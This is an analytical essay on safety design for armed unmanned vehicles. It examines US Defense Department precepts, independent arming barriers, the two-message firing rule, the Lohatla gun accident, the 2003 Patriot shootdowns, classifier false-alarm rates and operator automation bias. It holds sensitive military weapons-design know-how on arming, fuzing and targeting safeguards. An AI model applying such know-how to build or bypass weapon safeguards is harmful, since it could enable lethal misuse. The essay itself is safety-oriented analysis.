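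Controls that look alike on different consoles should also do the same thing. The two consoles at Nogales looked almost identical, which made it easier to miss that the same lever did a different job on each. If a red button stops a ground robot but cuts the engine of a drone, anyone who operates both will sooner or later press it at the wrong moment. A shared "abort" control could instead put each vehicle into its own safe state, with the engine cut-off on a separate control.

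Standardisation also spreads any mistake in the layout to the whole fleet, so it would be wise to test a common layout with operators of several kinds of vehicle before making it compulsory.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

In 2007, the Department of Defense had no quantifiable data on how many unmanned systems one person could operate, or how much information would overwhelm that person. It left each program to work out how much responsibility it could safely give a vehicle. The 2021 guide gives no number either. It recommends limiting the number of actions the operator must take and ranking them so that critical tasks come first.

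In the crash near Nogales, the emergency overwhelmed the pilot even though four people were in the control station for a single aircraft. The NTSB reasoned that one pilot might manage routine flying but that an emergency could quickly overload them, and it recommended having a backup pilot readily available. A ratio of operators to vehicles based only on routine flying would therefore be misleading.

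A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each vehicle needs its operator's full attention for three minutes in every hour, at random times. The probability *p* that a given vehicle needs help at any moment is then 0.05. With *n* vehicles, the probability that at least two need help at once is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| Vehicles | Operator's average workload | Time when at least two need help |
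|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 100% | 26% |

On average, an operator with ten vehicles is idle half the time. Yet for about five minutes in every hour, at least one vehicle in trouble has to wait. The true waiting time would be higher, because a vehicle that waits stays in trouble longer. The formula also assumes that the vehicles fail independently, but a jammer or a faulty software update could affect all ten at once.

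The number of vehicles one operator can acceptably supervise depends mostly on what each vehicle can safely do while it waits for attention. A ground robot stopped in a secure depot can share its operator with many others, but a drone low on fuel cannot. Trials should include simultaneous failures and measure the longest wait as well as the average workload. A second operator could take some of the vehicles when workload is high, although each handover would carry its own risks.

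### Hostile takeover

In one of the 2021 guide's examples, someone takes over an unmanned boat and orders it to ram its host ship. In another, false video from a boat misleads a ship's crew about threats. Under MIL-STD-882E, a mishap is unintentional, so a strict reader could leave hostile takeover to the security staff because the attacker intends the collision. The guide evidently takes "unintentional" to mean unintended by the owner. This makes more sense, since the ship's crew need protection from a collision whether a hacker or a broken rudder causes it.

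The usual risk calculation relies on failure rates, such as that of a rudder. It does not fit a hostile takeover of the vehicle, because an attacker can wait until the boat is alongside a ship. Engineers can estimate how hard an attack would be, but they should be wary of turning that estimate into a probability per hour.

Authentication establishes that a message comes from its claimed sender. In a common method, the station and the vehicle share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from each command and a running number, and sends the code with the command. The vehicle repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ or if it has already seen the number. An attacker without the key cannot forge or alter a command, or replay an old one. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an attacker who made 1,000 guesses a second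 for a day would have roughly a 1 in 200 billion chance of success. An ordinary checksum detects garbled messages but does not stop an attacker, because anyone can calculate it.

The vehicle's video and status reports also need authentication, because an enemy could otherwise falsify them to deceive the operator. Authentication does not prevent jamming or stop an authorized operator from giving a bad order.

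General machinery rules rarely go this far, because they are written for sites that somebody controls. An army has to assume that the enemy will eventually capture a control station with valid keys inside. The command entity must then be able to cancel that station's authority quickly, and each station needs its own key so that cancelling one does not disable the rest. If a vehicle rejects its own operator because a key has expired, it should respond as it would to a lost link.

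## Weapons that fire when nobody intended it

A weapon can fire without a command, and checking who sends commands does not prevent that. A short circuit can ignite a rocket motor, a worn switch can close by itself, and an operator can accidentally lean on a button. The Department of Defense lists inadvertent firing as a mishap, but its 2007 glossary has no entry for the term.

### What counts as inadvertent firing

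A weapon fires inadvertently when no authorised person intended any firing and no authorised rule provided for one. The definition includes rules because software may fire some weapons under conditions that a person set in advance. The eighth operational precept in the Department of Defense's 2021 guide allows for this by calling for either human consent, or the control entity's consent together with criteria that the operator has established or verified.

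Two other mistakes can look the same to anyone nearby, but they need different remedies:

| Event | What somebody intended | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent firing | No firing at all | A short circuit ignites a missile's motor on a parked drone | Keep power away from the weapon |
| Firing the wrong weapon | To fire a different weapon | An operator selects a smoke grenade, but the machine gun fires | Show which weapon is about to fire |
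| Unintended engagement | To fire this weapon at something else | A gun fires at a friendly truck that looked like an enemy one | Identify targets better |

The smoke grenade comes from the 2007 guide, in which the ground vehicle gave its operator no feedback about the weapon.

The sixth design precept of 2007 covers "uncommanded" firing, which is too narrow because an operator who bumps the fire button has sent a command without meaning to. The precept's own example addresses this kind of accident. Smoke grenades on a ground vehicle need several actions to fire, so bumping one control does not set them off. The 2021 wording, "unintended", covers both a bumped button and a short circuit.

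Both guides also describe a defensive weapon that could release its energy because of a false radar image if nobody has isolated the power. Whether this is inadvertent firing depends on what people had authorised. If a ship is in harbour with the weapon on standby, nobody intended it to fire at anything, so the firing is inadvertent. If the commander has switched on automatic defence at sea, the weapon is authorised to fire at any contact that looks like an incoming missile. Firing at a false image is then an unintended engagement, because the weapon fires as authorised but at a target that isn't there.

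Isolating the weapon's power prevents the accident in harbour, whatever the radar shows. At sea, the weapon needs power to defend the ship, so designers would have to prevent the accident by improving the radar processing or adding a second sensor to confirm the contact. Both guides give the example under power isolation, so it probably refers to something like the harbour case.

The sixth design precept of 2021 concerns friendly and unintended targets, but one of its examples is a training mode that disables fire-control communications so that no message gets through by accident. This example would fit better under the fourth design precept, with the other barriers against inadvertent firing.

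### Loading late and isolating power

A weapon without ammunition or power cannot fire, so the simplest safeguard is to keep it unloaded or unpowered for as long as possible. Suppose a drone flies for ten hours and needs a live missile for only 15 minutes. If an electrical fault is equally likely at any time, powering the missile only for those 15 minutes cuts its exposure to such a fault to a fortieth.

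Removing the crew makes it harder to delay loading a weapon. A tank's loader can wait until the last moment to put a round in the gun, but a drone has to take off with its missile already attached. On many unmanned vehicles only energising can wait, so people on the ground must work around a loaded vehicle before launch. The 2007 advice is to use the procedures that already define loading and arming areas for manned systems.

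The Department of Defense's 2007 team accepted that some users would need weapons ready to fire as soon as possible. A gun that defends a base against rockets may have only a few seconds to respond, so soldiers may leave it energised for weeks. They then depend on the other barriers to prevent unintended firing.

Isolating power means putting a physical gap, such as an open relay, between the energy source and the weapon. Engineers call this gap an inhibit. The gap should be close to the weapon, because a short circuit or a strong radio transmitter can still put current into the wires between the gap and the weapon. The 2007 guide also recommends that the final switch in the firing circuit have only one function. If the same switch also released an empty fuel tank, a routine command to drop the tank could fire a missile.

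Under the 2021 guide, the isolation should also be verifiable. A voltage sensor on the weapon's side of the relay would show whether the relay had opened. The 2007 guide gives the example of a gun mount with a mechanical safety. The operator of a manned vehicle can easily check the safety, but nobody is there to check it when the mount is used on an unmanned vehicle.

### When barriers fail together

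Any single safety feature can fail, so both guides recommend at least two independent ones, each able to prevent the weapon from arming, launching or firing. The 2007 glossary gives two tests for independence.

Under MIL-STD-1316, the American standard for fuze safety, a safety feature is independent if its integrity does not depend on whether the other features work or fail. In a NASA guidebook on software safety, two inhibits are independent only if no single failure, error, event or environment can eliminate both.

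If two switches sit side by side in a compartment that floods with seawater, they pass the first test because neither affects the other, but they fail the NASA test because the water defeats both. Programs should use the NASA test for every pair of barriers, because the first test can miss a common outside cause.

The ground robot's two relays showed how a shared cause weakens a second barrier, and a formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose each of two barriers fails on one mission in 1,000, and the weapon fires if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that a fraction *β* of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that defeats both. With *p* as the probability that one barrier fails, the total is:

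P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With *β* at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, roughly 51 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

| Shared-cause fraction | Unintended firings per million missions | Expected number in 200,000 missions |
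|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 11 | 2 |
| 5% | 51 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 20 |

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each fly or drive 200 missions would reach 200,000 missions. The fractions are only illustrative, and the right fraction for a real weapon depends on how much its barriers have in common.

Adding a third barrier of the same kind lowers the risk in the 5% case only from 51 in a million to 50 if the same cause defeats all three. Keeping two barriers but cutting the shared fraction to 1% lowers it to 11. Designers gain more from making two barriers different, for example by pairing a mechanical lock with an electrical switch on another power supply, than from adding a copy. As with the relays, the risk matrix would not show the difference.

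The 2007 guide overstates what the general standard requires for fault tolerance. It justifies its tenth design precept by saying that MIL-STD-882 "requires two-fault tolerance", meaning that a system stays safe after any two faults. But it cites a section of MIL-STD-882D that it labels "non-mandatory", so a contractor could fairly refuse to treat two-fault tolerance as a requirement.

The same precept is also inconsistent about how many barriers are needed. It calls for surviving any two faults, which takes three independent barriers, and in its example the operator must take three independent actions to fire. But its detailed advice sets a minimum of two safety features, which can survive only one fault. In 2021 the Department of Defense dropped the two-fault wording and kept the two-feature minimum. A program that wants two-fault tolerance should write it into the contract, since neither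 guide can impose it.

### The right weapon in a safe direction

A vehicle with several weapons can receive a command for one and pass it to another. Both guides recommend giving each weapon a unique identifier and having it obey only commands that contain that identifier. If a wiring fault sends missile 2's firing command to missile 3 as well, missile 3 ignores it.

An identifier would not necessarily have helped the operator who fired a machine gun instead of a smoke grenade. If the selector was in the wrong position, the console would have sent the machine gun's identifier and the gun would have fired. The operator also needed confirmation of which weapon was selected. Under the thirteenth design precept of 2007, the system identifies the weapon to the authorised entity before firing, so the screen could show "machine gun" while there was still time to cancel.

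The 2021 guide has no equivalent precept. It keeps the identifiers and calls for positive identification of the vehicle's weapon system, but it does not require this before each firing. Restoring that wording would take very little effort. The identifier should also belong to the weapon rather than its mounting point. Otherwise, the display could be wrong after a crew reloads a rack with a different missile.

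The guides use the term "no-point/no-fire" areas for arcs in which a gun must not aim or shoot because part of the vehicle is in the way. In one example, a vehicle used the wrong area and fired into its own structure. In another, a self-defence weapon opened fire just after the same vehicle had launched an offensive weapon, and the two weapons collided. An area may therefore have to exist for only a second or two, while a missile crosses the gun's line of fire.

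A no-fire zone needs a margin around the object it protects. If a turret turns at 60 degrees per second and the gun takes a tenth of a second to stop firing, the barrel sweeps another 6 degrees in that time. If the zone began exactly at the edge of an antenna, the last rounds could hit the antenna.

Designers can enforce a no-point zone with a "soft" stop in software or a "hard" stop, such as a steel block that stops the turret. Software can adjust the zone when somebody raises a mast, but it fails if the angle sensor is wrong. A steel block doesn't depend on the sensor, but its position is fixed. It seems best to use the block for directions that are never safe and software for the rest. A no-point zone also limits the harm if every other barrier fails and the gun fires.

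In 2007, this precept covered only a vehicle's own structure and weapons. The 2021 version adds other friendly unmanned systems. This makes sense for vehicles that move in groups, but a fixed block cannot protect a neighbour that keeps changing position. One of the new examples, in which a drone loses navigation control and hits others in its swarm, does not involve firing.

### Fuzes and rocket motors

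Bombs, missiles and explosive shells have further barriers inside them. A fuze sets off the warhead and must not do so before the munition reaches the intended position or time. MIL-STD-1316 covers fuze safety, and MIL-STD-1901A covers the ignition of rocket and missile motors. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide cites both in support of late arming.

The guide also recommends using environmental forces, wherever possible, to enable safety features. An artillery shell's fuze can stay locked until it senses the acceleration of firing and then the spin of flight. A software error cannot produce either one, and a fall from a truck should not produce both, so neither should make the shell explode. After sensing both, the fuze arms only once the shell is a safe distance from the people who fired it.

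Some unmanned systems make this harder. A small bomb dropped from a hovering drone is not accelerated by a gun and may not spin. Its designers might use the airflow during the fall, but there is little airflow when the bomb is dropped from a low height. A one-way attack drone is easier because it can sense its launch and then its airspeed over a long flight.

MIL-STD-1316 allows no more than one failure in a million before the arming sequence begins, and MIL-STD-1901A applies a comparable limit to rocket motors. Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such a rate, because 95% confidence would require about three million trials without a failure. Engineers therefore have to calculate the rate from the parts and barriers, and as the 5% example shows, a small shared cause of failure can make the result wrong by a factor of 50.

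Engineers can test another figure from MIL-STD-1316. The standard defines the maximum no-fire stimulus as the level, for instance of electric current, at which an initiator has a 0.995 probability of neither firing nor becoming unsafe, with 95% confidence. Engineers could show this by applying that current to 598 initiators without a failure, because 0.995 to the power of 598 is just under 0.05. One initiator in 200 might still fire at that current, so designers also have to keep stray currents well below it.

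Fuze standards leave large gaps because a fuze guards only against an unintended explosion. An ordinary bullet has no fuze, and a bomb that falls from a drone can kill somebody without exploding. The vehicle therefore needs its own barriers against unintended firing and release.

The Department of Defense strengthened the fuze guidance in 2021. A design should now prevent premature arming even if "any or all" of its electrical safety features fail, which in practice seems to require at least one mechanical barrier. The guidance also rules out letting artificial intelligence control ignition circuits, bomb racks and similar subsystems. Taken literally, this conflicts with the precepts that let software fire a weapon under preset criteria. One workable reading is that such software may request a shot but must not be able to bypass the hardware that keeps the weapon safe.

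### Two messages before a shot

The fifteenth design precept in the Department of Defense's 2007 guide applies the idea of separate barriers to commands. A weapon may fire only after at least two independent, unique and validated messages, normally one to arm and one to fire. The messages must come from the authorised entity in the proper order, and each must result from a separate action.

The precept ends with "Both messages should not originate within the UMS launching platform." This probably means that at least one message must come from outside the vehicle. It could also mean that neither message may come from the vehicle, but in one of the examples, satellite positioning on board a drone controls when its weapons can arm, and the fire command comes from a different entity.

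The table applies the rule to some messages that a weapon might receive:

| What happens | What the weapon does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An operator arms it, then separately orders it to fire | Fires | Both messages are valid and in order |
| Software has chosen a target, and an arming message arrives | Holds fire | Arming is not an order to fire |
| The operator sends "fire" before "arm", but the radio network delivers them the other way round | Holds fire | The order of sending counts |
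| The operator arms missile 1 and orders missile 2 to fire | Neither missile fires | Neither has received both messages |
| One button press makes the console send both messages | Fires | It cannot tell that there was only one action |

The last row describes a serious weakness. The vehicle can check messages, but only the design of the console can guarantee that they come from separate actions. An engineer who adds a shortcut to the console to save time could remove the protection without changing anything on the vehicle. A software fault in the console could also generate both messages, a shared cause like the seawater in the switch compartment.

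The rule does not require two people, so one operator who wrongly believes that a test range is empty can still arm and fire the weapon in the correct order. A second person might notice the mistake, unless both are watching the same frozen screen.

In 2021, the Department of Defense moved the two-message rule from precept 15, which now concerns common controls, to the supporting details of the fourth design precept. It also changed "shall" to "should", which has little effect because the 2007 document was also only a guide. The move matters more because programs should document any deviation from the precepts themselves, but not from the supporting details. A program that claimed to meet the fourth precept in another way could therefore omit the two messages without recording a deviation.

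The details under the tenth design precept also extend the rule to all safety-significant commands. This is sensible for self-destruct commands, but programs should exempt emergency stops and other commands that make the system safer.

### A mode that fires by itself

One of the Department of Defense guide's 2007 examples under the two-message rule is a Navy weapons system with a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL. Once somebody enables this mode, the system needs no further human input to find aircraft and other air contacts, evaluate the threat, declare some of them targets, assign weapons and engage the targets until it has destroyed them. The guide does not explain whether the mode complies with the rule or is a warning.

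Enabling the mode is clearly one action. The answer depends on what counts as the other:

| Possible second action | Does the mode comply? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The software decides to fire | Yes | A false radar image can complete the sequence |
| A person separately releases the weapons when enabling the mode | Yes, if the system requires it | Bumping one switch cannot start automatic fire |
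| A person approves each shot | No | The mode loses its purpose against fast missiles |

The 2007 definition of an authorised entity includes software, which supports the first reading. The guide forbids a system from firing "based solely on" an arming command, but AUTO-SPECIAL also waits for a contact that meets its criteria. On this reading, nearly any autonomous weapon with an on switch would pass, so the rule would add almost no protection.

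Requiring approval for each shot is the safest interpretation. It suits a drone that has minutes to attack a building but is poorly suited to defence against missiles that arrive within seconds.

The second reading best fits the definition of inadvertent firing. The weapon should require two deliberate human actions before it can fire in this mode, and the permission should expire after a set time. Once both actions have been taken, each shot follows a rule that a person put in force, so a shot at a false contact is an error of target selection. On an unmanned ship, at least one of the two actions should come from outside the vessel. The weapon's power should be off whenever the mode is off, so that neither a software fault nor a false contact can start an engagement.

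The 2021 guide no longer uses the example with the two-message rule, but its operational precept on consent supports the same reading, because it has a person establish or verify the criteria before software can consent to fire.

### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon GDF Mk 5, had a crew of four, but it also had powered drives and an electric firing mode with computerised limits, so its failure is directly relevant to the barriers that an unmanned gun needs.

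Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota described the accident to parliament four days later (*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, Mail & Guardian, 2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing north at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung all the way to the left and fired along the line.

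Accounts of the burst differ widely. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported the next day that the gun had fired hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines. Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported eight shells in two seconds.

Lekota's figures imply that one barrel fired at least 7,200 rounds a minute, but the gun's nominal rate is about 550. At the nominal rate, 15 to 20 shots would take roughly two seconds. Lekota's shot count therefore fits Engelbrecht's duration better than the figures within either account fit each other. Hosken and colleagues described an officer who risked her life trying to stop the gun, but she would have had almost no chance to stop it in two seconds.

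A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), the connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and a selector lever for the hand-operated drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The board's technical committee also found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new tests before the army accepted the guns again. The trade publication Army Technology later called the fault a design flaw.

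Suspicion first fell on the software. ITWeb reported a claim that the guns had been fitted with automatic controls they were not designed for, and that Oerlikon, their maker, took no part in the upgrade because of the arms embargo against South Africa. The board and the police both ruled out a software fault. Their finding is credible, since the army had set the guns to manual and inspectors found the same kind of broken part in other guns. But if Oerlikon had no part in the upgrade, it is less clear who should have warned the army about the pins.

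The board and the police found no negligence, but Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been some. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which would have kept the gun within its arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. A soldiers' union demanded that independent experts inspect and certify all similar weapons, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007).

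Young's claim is compatible with the board's finding, since a broken pin could have let the gun swing and a missing end-stop could have let it swing far enough to hit the other crews. But Young's evidence is second-hand, and the published accounts do not show whether the stops were in place. They also do not explain how the gun could swing when, according to Lekota, crews clamped the barrels in manual mode.

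The firing may not have been inadvertent, because a broken gearbox connection does not fire a gun. If the crew had resumed firing at the target when the gun swung, they intended the shots but not the direction. Requiring two separate messages to arm and fire the gun would then have made no difference, because the crew would already have sent both. A steel end-stop, or a switch that cut the firing circuit as soon as the barrel left its arc, could have saved the soldiers whether or not the crew meant to fire.

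Lekota also said that the computerised boundaries applied in electric mode, when crews did not clamp the barrels. In manual mode, the clamp may therefore have been the only barrier against swinging. An unmanned gun should keep its firing-arc limits in every mode, including after a repair, and its first movement after a repair should be without ammunition.

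## Weapons that engage the wrong target

An armed vehicle can kill the wrong people even when it rejects every invalid command and keeps its gun inside the permitted arc, if the person or software that chose the target was mistaken about it. The main US policy on such mistakes is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in 2023.

The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A missile strike that destroys the intended tank and a crowded bus beside it can therefore count as an unintended engagement.

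### When everything works and the target is wrong

A robot can fire on a friendly truck even when every component meets its specification, because the enemy may drive the same model and nothing in the specification can establish who is driving. The camera takes a sharp picture of the truck. The classifier, the software that sorts objects into categories, correctly finds that the picture resembles the enemy trucks in its training data, and the gun hits what it was aimed at.

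Old information can have the same effect. The United States mistakenly struck a girls' school early in its war with Iran because reportedly outdated data listed the building as a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If that account is right, a more accurate missile would not have prevented the mistake. Commanders did intend to hit that building, so the strike fits the definition of unintended only if "intend" refers to what they believed the building was. The definition has to be read this way, because otherwise it would exclude most cases of mistaken identity.

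The directive's definition of "failure" is broad enough to cover engagements of the wrong target. It includes decoys, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as broken parts and coding errors. A contractor therefore cannot rule out a failure by showing that every part passed its test.

Inadvertent firing is a separate problem because nobody intended any shot. An unlawful order is also separate because somebody intends the harm. If a commander knowingly orders a drone to attack a protected hospital and it does so, the drone has hit its intended target. Better sensors would not prevent that, though a subordinate who refused the order might. A lawful order that software carries out unlawfully is harder to classify. If a commander tells a robot to halt a convoy and its software does so by shooting the ambulance in front, the engagement is unintended because nobody chose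 the ambulance.

### Three precepts about targets

The 2007 guide listed firing on unintended targets as its third top-level mishap, but none of its nineteen design precepts dealt with the target's identity. The closest, the thirteenth, dealt with the weapon's identity, but an operator who knows that missile 2 is selected may still be wrong about what it is pointing at. The abort precept could stop a mistaken attack only after somebody noticed the mistake.

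The Department of Defense's 2021 safety precepts for unmanned systems address this hazard. Under the sixth design precept, designers should minimise the risk of firing on friendly or unintended targets. Under the fourteenth, autonomous functions should select and engage only targets that an authorised human has predefined. The eighth operational precept, on consent to fire, also applies.

In one example under the sixth precept, a control entity mistakenly asks to fire on friendly forces, and the command entity recognises them and refuses. This check works if the command entity has information the control entity lacks, such as position reports from the friendly unit, but it adds little if both rely on the same unclear picture. The guide also calls for design features that prevent such errors when no person is watching, but none of its examples would identify a target without a person.

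The notes to these precepts differ on how much a person must approve. Under the note to the fourteenth design precept, software may recommend targets, but the operator must approve each one before the system engages it. Under the note to the eighth operational precept, launching the vehicle can itself count as authorisation to fire. A program could cite either note. The stricter rule seems right for any attack on people, and the looser one could suit a weapon that searches for a particular radar far out at sea.

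### What counts as predefined

A person could predefine one object, a group of objects or a whole type of object. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected, to attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. The 2021 guide uses the same term, so its fourteenth design precept should have the same limit.

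However, a target group may not stay together. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks supposedly from that formation. If they may, approval to attack one formation becomes approval to attack any tank in the area, which the definition was meant to exclude.

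Homing missiles pose a similar problem. The directive treats a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's field of view when it switches on. If a bus has driven into the target area since launch, the missile may lock on to it instead.

### How long an approval should last

The fourteenth design precept's notes call for approved targets to have an expiry time that suits the mission. They give no figure or method, but a simple calculation can provide a starting point. If a vehicle can travel at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it could be anywhere within an area of:

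A = π(vt)²

The table assumes a tank that moves at 30 km/h, and one friendly or civilian vehicle per 10 km² that the classifier might confuse with it:

| Time since last sighting | Search area | Other vehicles that could be mistaken for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3 km² | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 20 km² | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 79 km² | 8 |
| 20 minutes | 314 km² | 31 |

Doubling the time quadruples the area. After 20 minutes, as in the tank example, the drones could meet about 31 wrong vehicles for each right one. Real tanks keep mostly to roads and passable ground, so the true figure may be lower, but roads also carry so much other traffic that I would not count on it.

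The time limit on an approval should run from when a sensor last detected the target, because an operator may approve an engagement based on an image that is already ten minutes old. The 2021 guide recommends a time stamp on sensor data used for target selection, which helps establish that starting point. Designers also have to plan for an approval that expires while the weapon is in the air. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from an operator. A one-way drone therefore needs somewhere harmless to crash if it ends the engagement.

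A building's use can change, so approval to strike a barracks should expire when the evidence that soldiers live there gets old, even if the coordinates are still accurate.

### When the classifier is faulty

The notes to the fourteenth design precept also cover what an armed system may do by itself when something goes wrong:

| Event | Targets a person has already approved | New targets |
|---|---|---|
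| Unexpected communications trouble | May engage until the approval expires | May not engage |
| Critical fault that could affect the safety of an engagement | May not engage | May not engage |
| Detected fault in target classification | May not engage, and must alert the operator | May not engage |

The difference between the rows makes sense because a broken classifier impairs the system's ability to recognise an approved target, while a broken radio does not. The rule seems too strict for a fixed target that the weapon finds by coordinates alone, and a program could reasonably document an exception.

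Holding fire can also kill people. If the classifier fails on a gun that protects a base from rockets, the crew needs another way to aim it or another gun to take over.

The fallback works only for faults that the system detects. The system can detect a covered lens, or a classifier that no longer recognises a stored test picture. But it raises no alert when a working classifier labels an ambulance as a tank, because the software is running normally. Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it reports a target.

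### Why two in three alarms can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 10 of them are hostile. A classifier flags 95% of the hostile vehicles and 2% of the others. On average, it produces 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 false ones, so about two in three alarms are false.

The same classifier classifies 98% of all vehicles correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate, but a broken classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

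The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of vehicles that are hostile to begin with:

| Hostile vehicles per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |

A trial with equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles would match the bottom row and make the weapon look very safe, but on an ordinary road the weapon would perform as in one of the top two rows.

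A second sensor with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from 19.8 to about 0.4 and still confirm 9 of the 10 hostile vehicles. This assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, but both would probably misidentify a friendly truck of a model the enemy uses.

Whether to fire on an alarm also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. With 19.8 false alarms for every 9.5 true ones, firing on all of them makes sense only if letting a hostile vehicle pass is more than about twice as bad as hitting a harmless one. That could be true when a missile may be heading for a crowded ship, but it is hard to imagine on a road full of families.

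### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has a crew, but its software classifies what the radar detects and can run much of an engagement automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

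The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, whose findings the Ministry of Defence released in 2004, concluded that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category covered missiles from around the world and were broader than the threat from Iraq justified. The software applied the criteria correctly, but they also fit a Tornado coming in to land.

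The board also thought the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, credited Patriot with success in all nine of its engagements with ballistic missiles. It criticised the system's identification of friendly aircraft, poor information sharing between units, and largely automatic operation. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units while Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so any aircraft a Patriot detected was almost certainly friendly. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly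 aircraft millions of times, which meant that even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody.

The board sensibly wanted operators to have more involvement and control. But a person was already making the decision in the crew that shot down the Tornado, and more control would have helped the crew only if they had also had more time or better information.

### Whether people correct the machine

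Experiments give some reason to doubt that an operator will catch a wrong recommendation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed the error.

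Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to a targeting decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which kind an unmarked image was and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their choice in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance.

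These participants were not trained soldiers, and the memory task was designed to leave them unsure. Experience may help people judge when to rely on AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore do more harm than good if it only makes operators comfortable with the software.

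In the road example, if an operator followed wrong recommendations 65% of the time, about 13 of the 19.8 false alarms would end in an attack, more than the 9.5 attacks on hostile vehicles. If the operator rejected nine in ten false alarms, only about two would end in an attack. Both cases have a "human in the loop", so programs should measure how often real operators follow wrong recommendations under time pressure.

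### May AI choose a target but not fire?

The fourth design precept in the 2021 guide bans AI from controlling bomb racks and ignition circuits. This seems to conflict with the fourteenth, which lets an autonomous system "select and engage" predefined targets, because an engagement normally ends with a weapon leaving its rack.

One way to resolve this is to distinguish autonomy from AI. A ship's gun can engage missiles using fixed rules about speed and heading, with no learned software. But the fourteenth precept's examples involve classification algorithms, which today are usually AI.

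It works better to separate the choice of a target from the release of the weapon, as the earlier reading of the fourth precept suggested. A shot might then go through these steps:

1. The AI classifier proposes a target and names the approved entry that it matches.
2. Simple, fully testable software checks that the approval is still valid, that the target is inside the permitted area and that no fault has appeared.
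3. If the mission's rules require it, an operator approves the shot.
4. The conventional software or the operator sends the arming and firing commands.
5. The hardware releases the weapon only if its safety features allow it, and the AI has no connection that could unlock them.

The second step is what the guide calls a deterministic checkpoint, a predictable point where a person or software can review a planned action and stop it.

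This reading satisfies both precepts, but it offers less protection than it appears to. The checking software checks only the classifier's label, not the vehicle, so an AI that doesn't control the bomb rack can still cause the weapon to kill the wrong people. If the classifier labels an ambulance in a permitted location as the approved tank, the approval and location checks both pass and the weapon fires.

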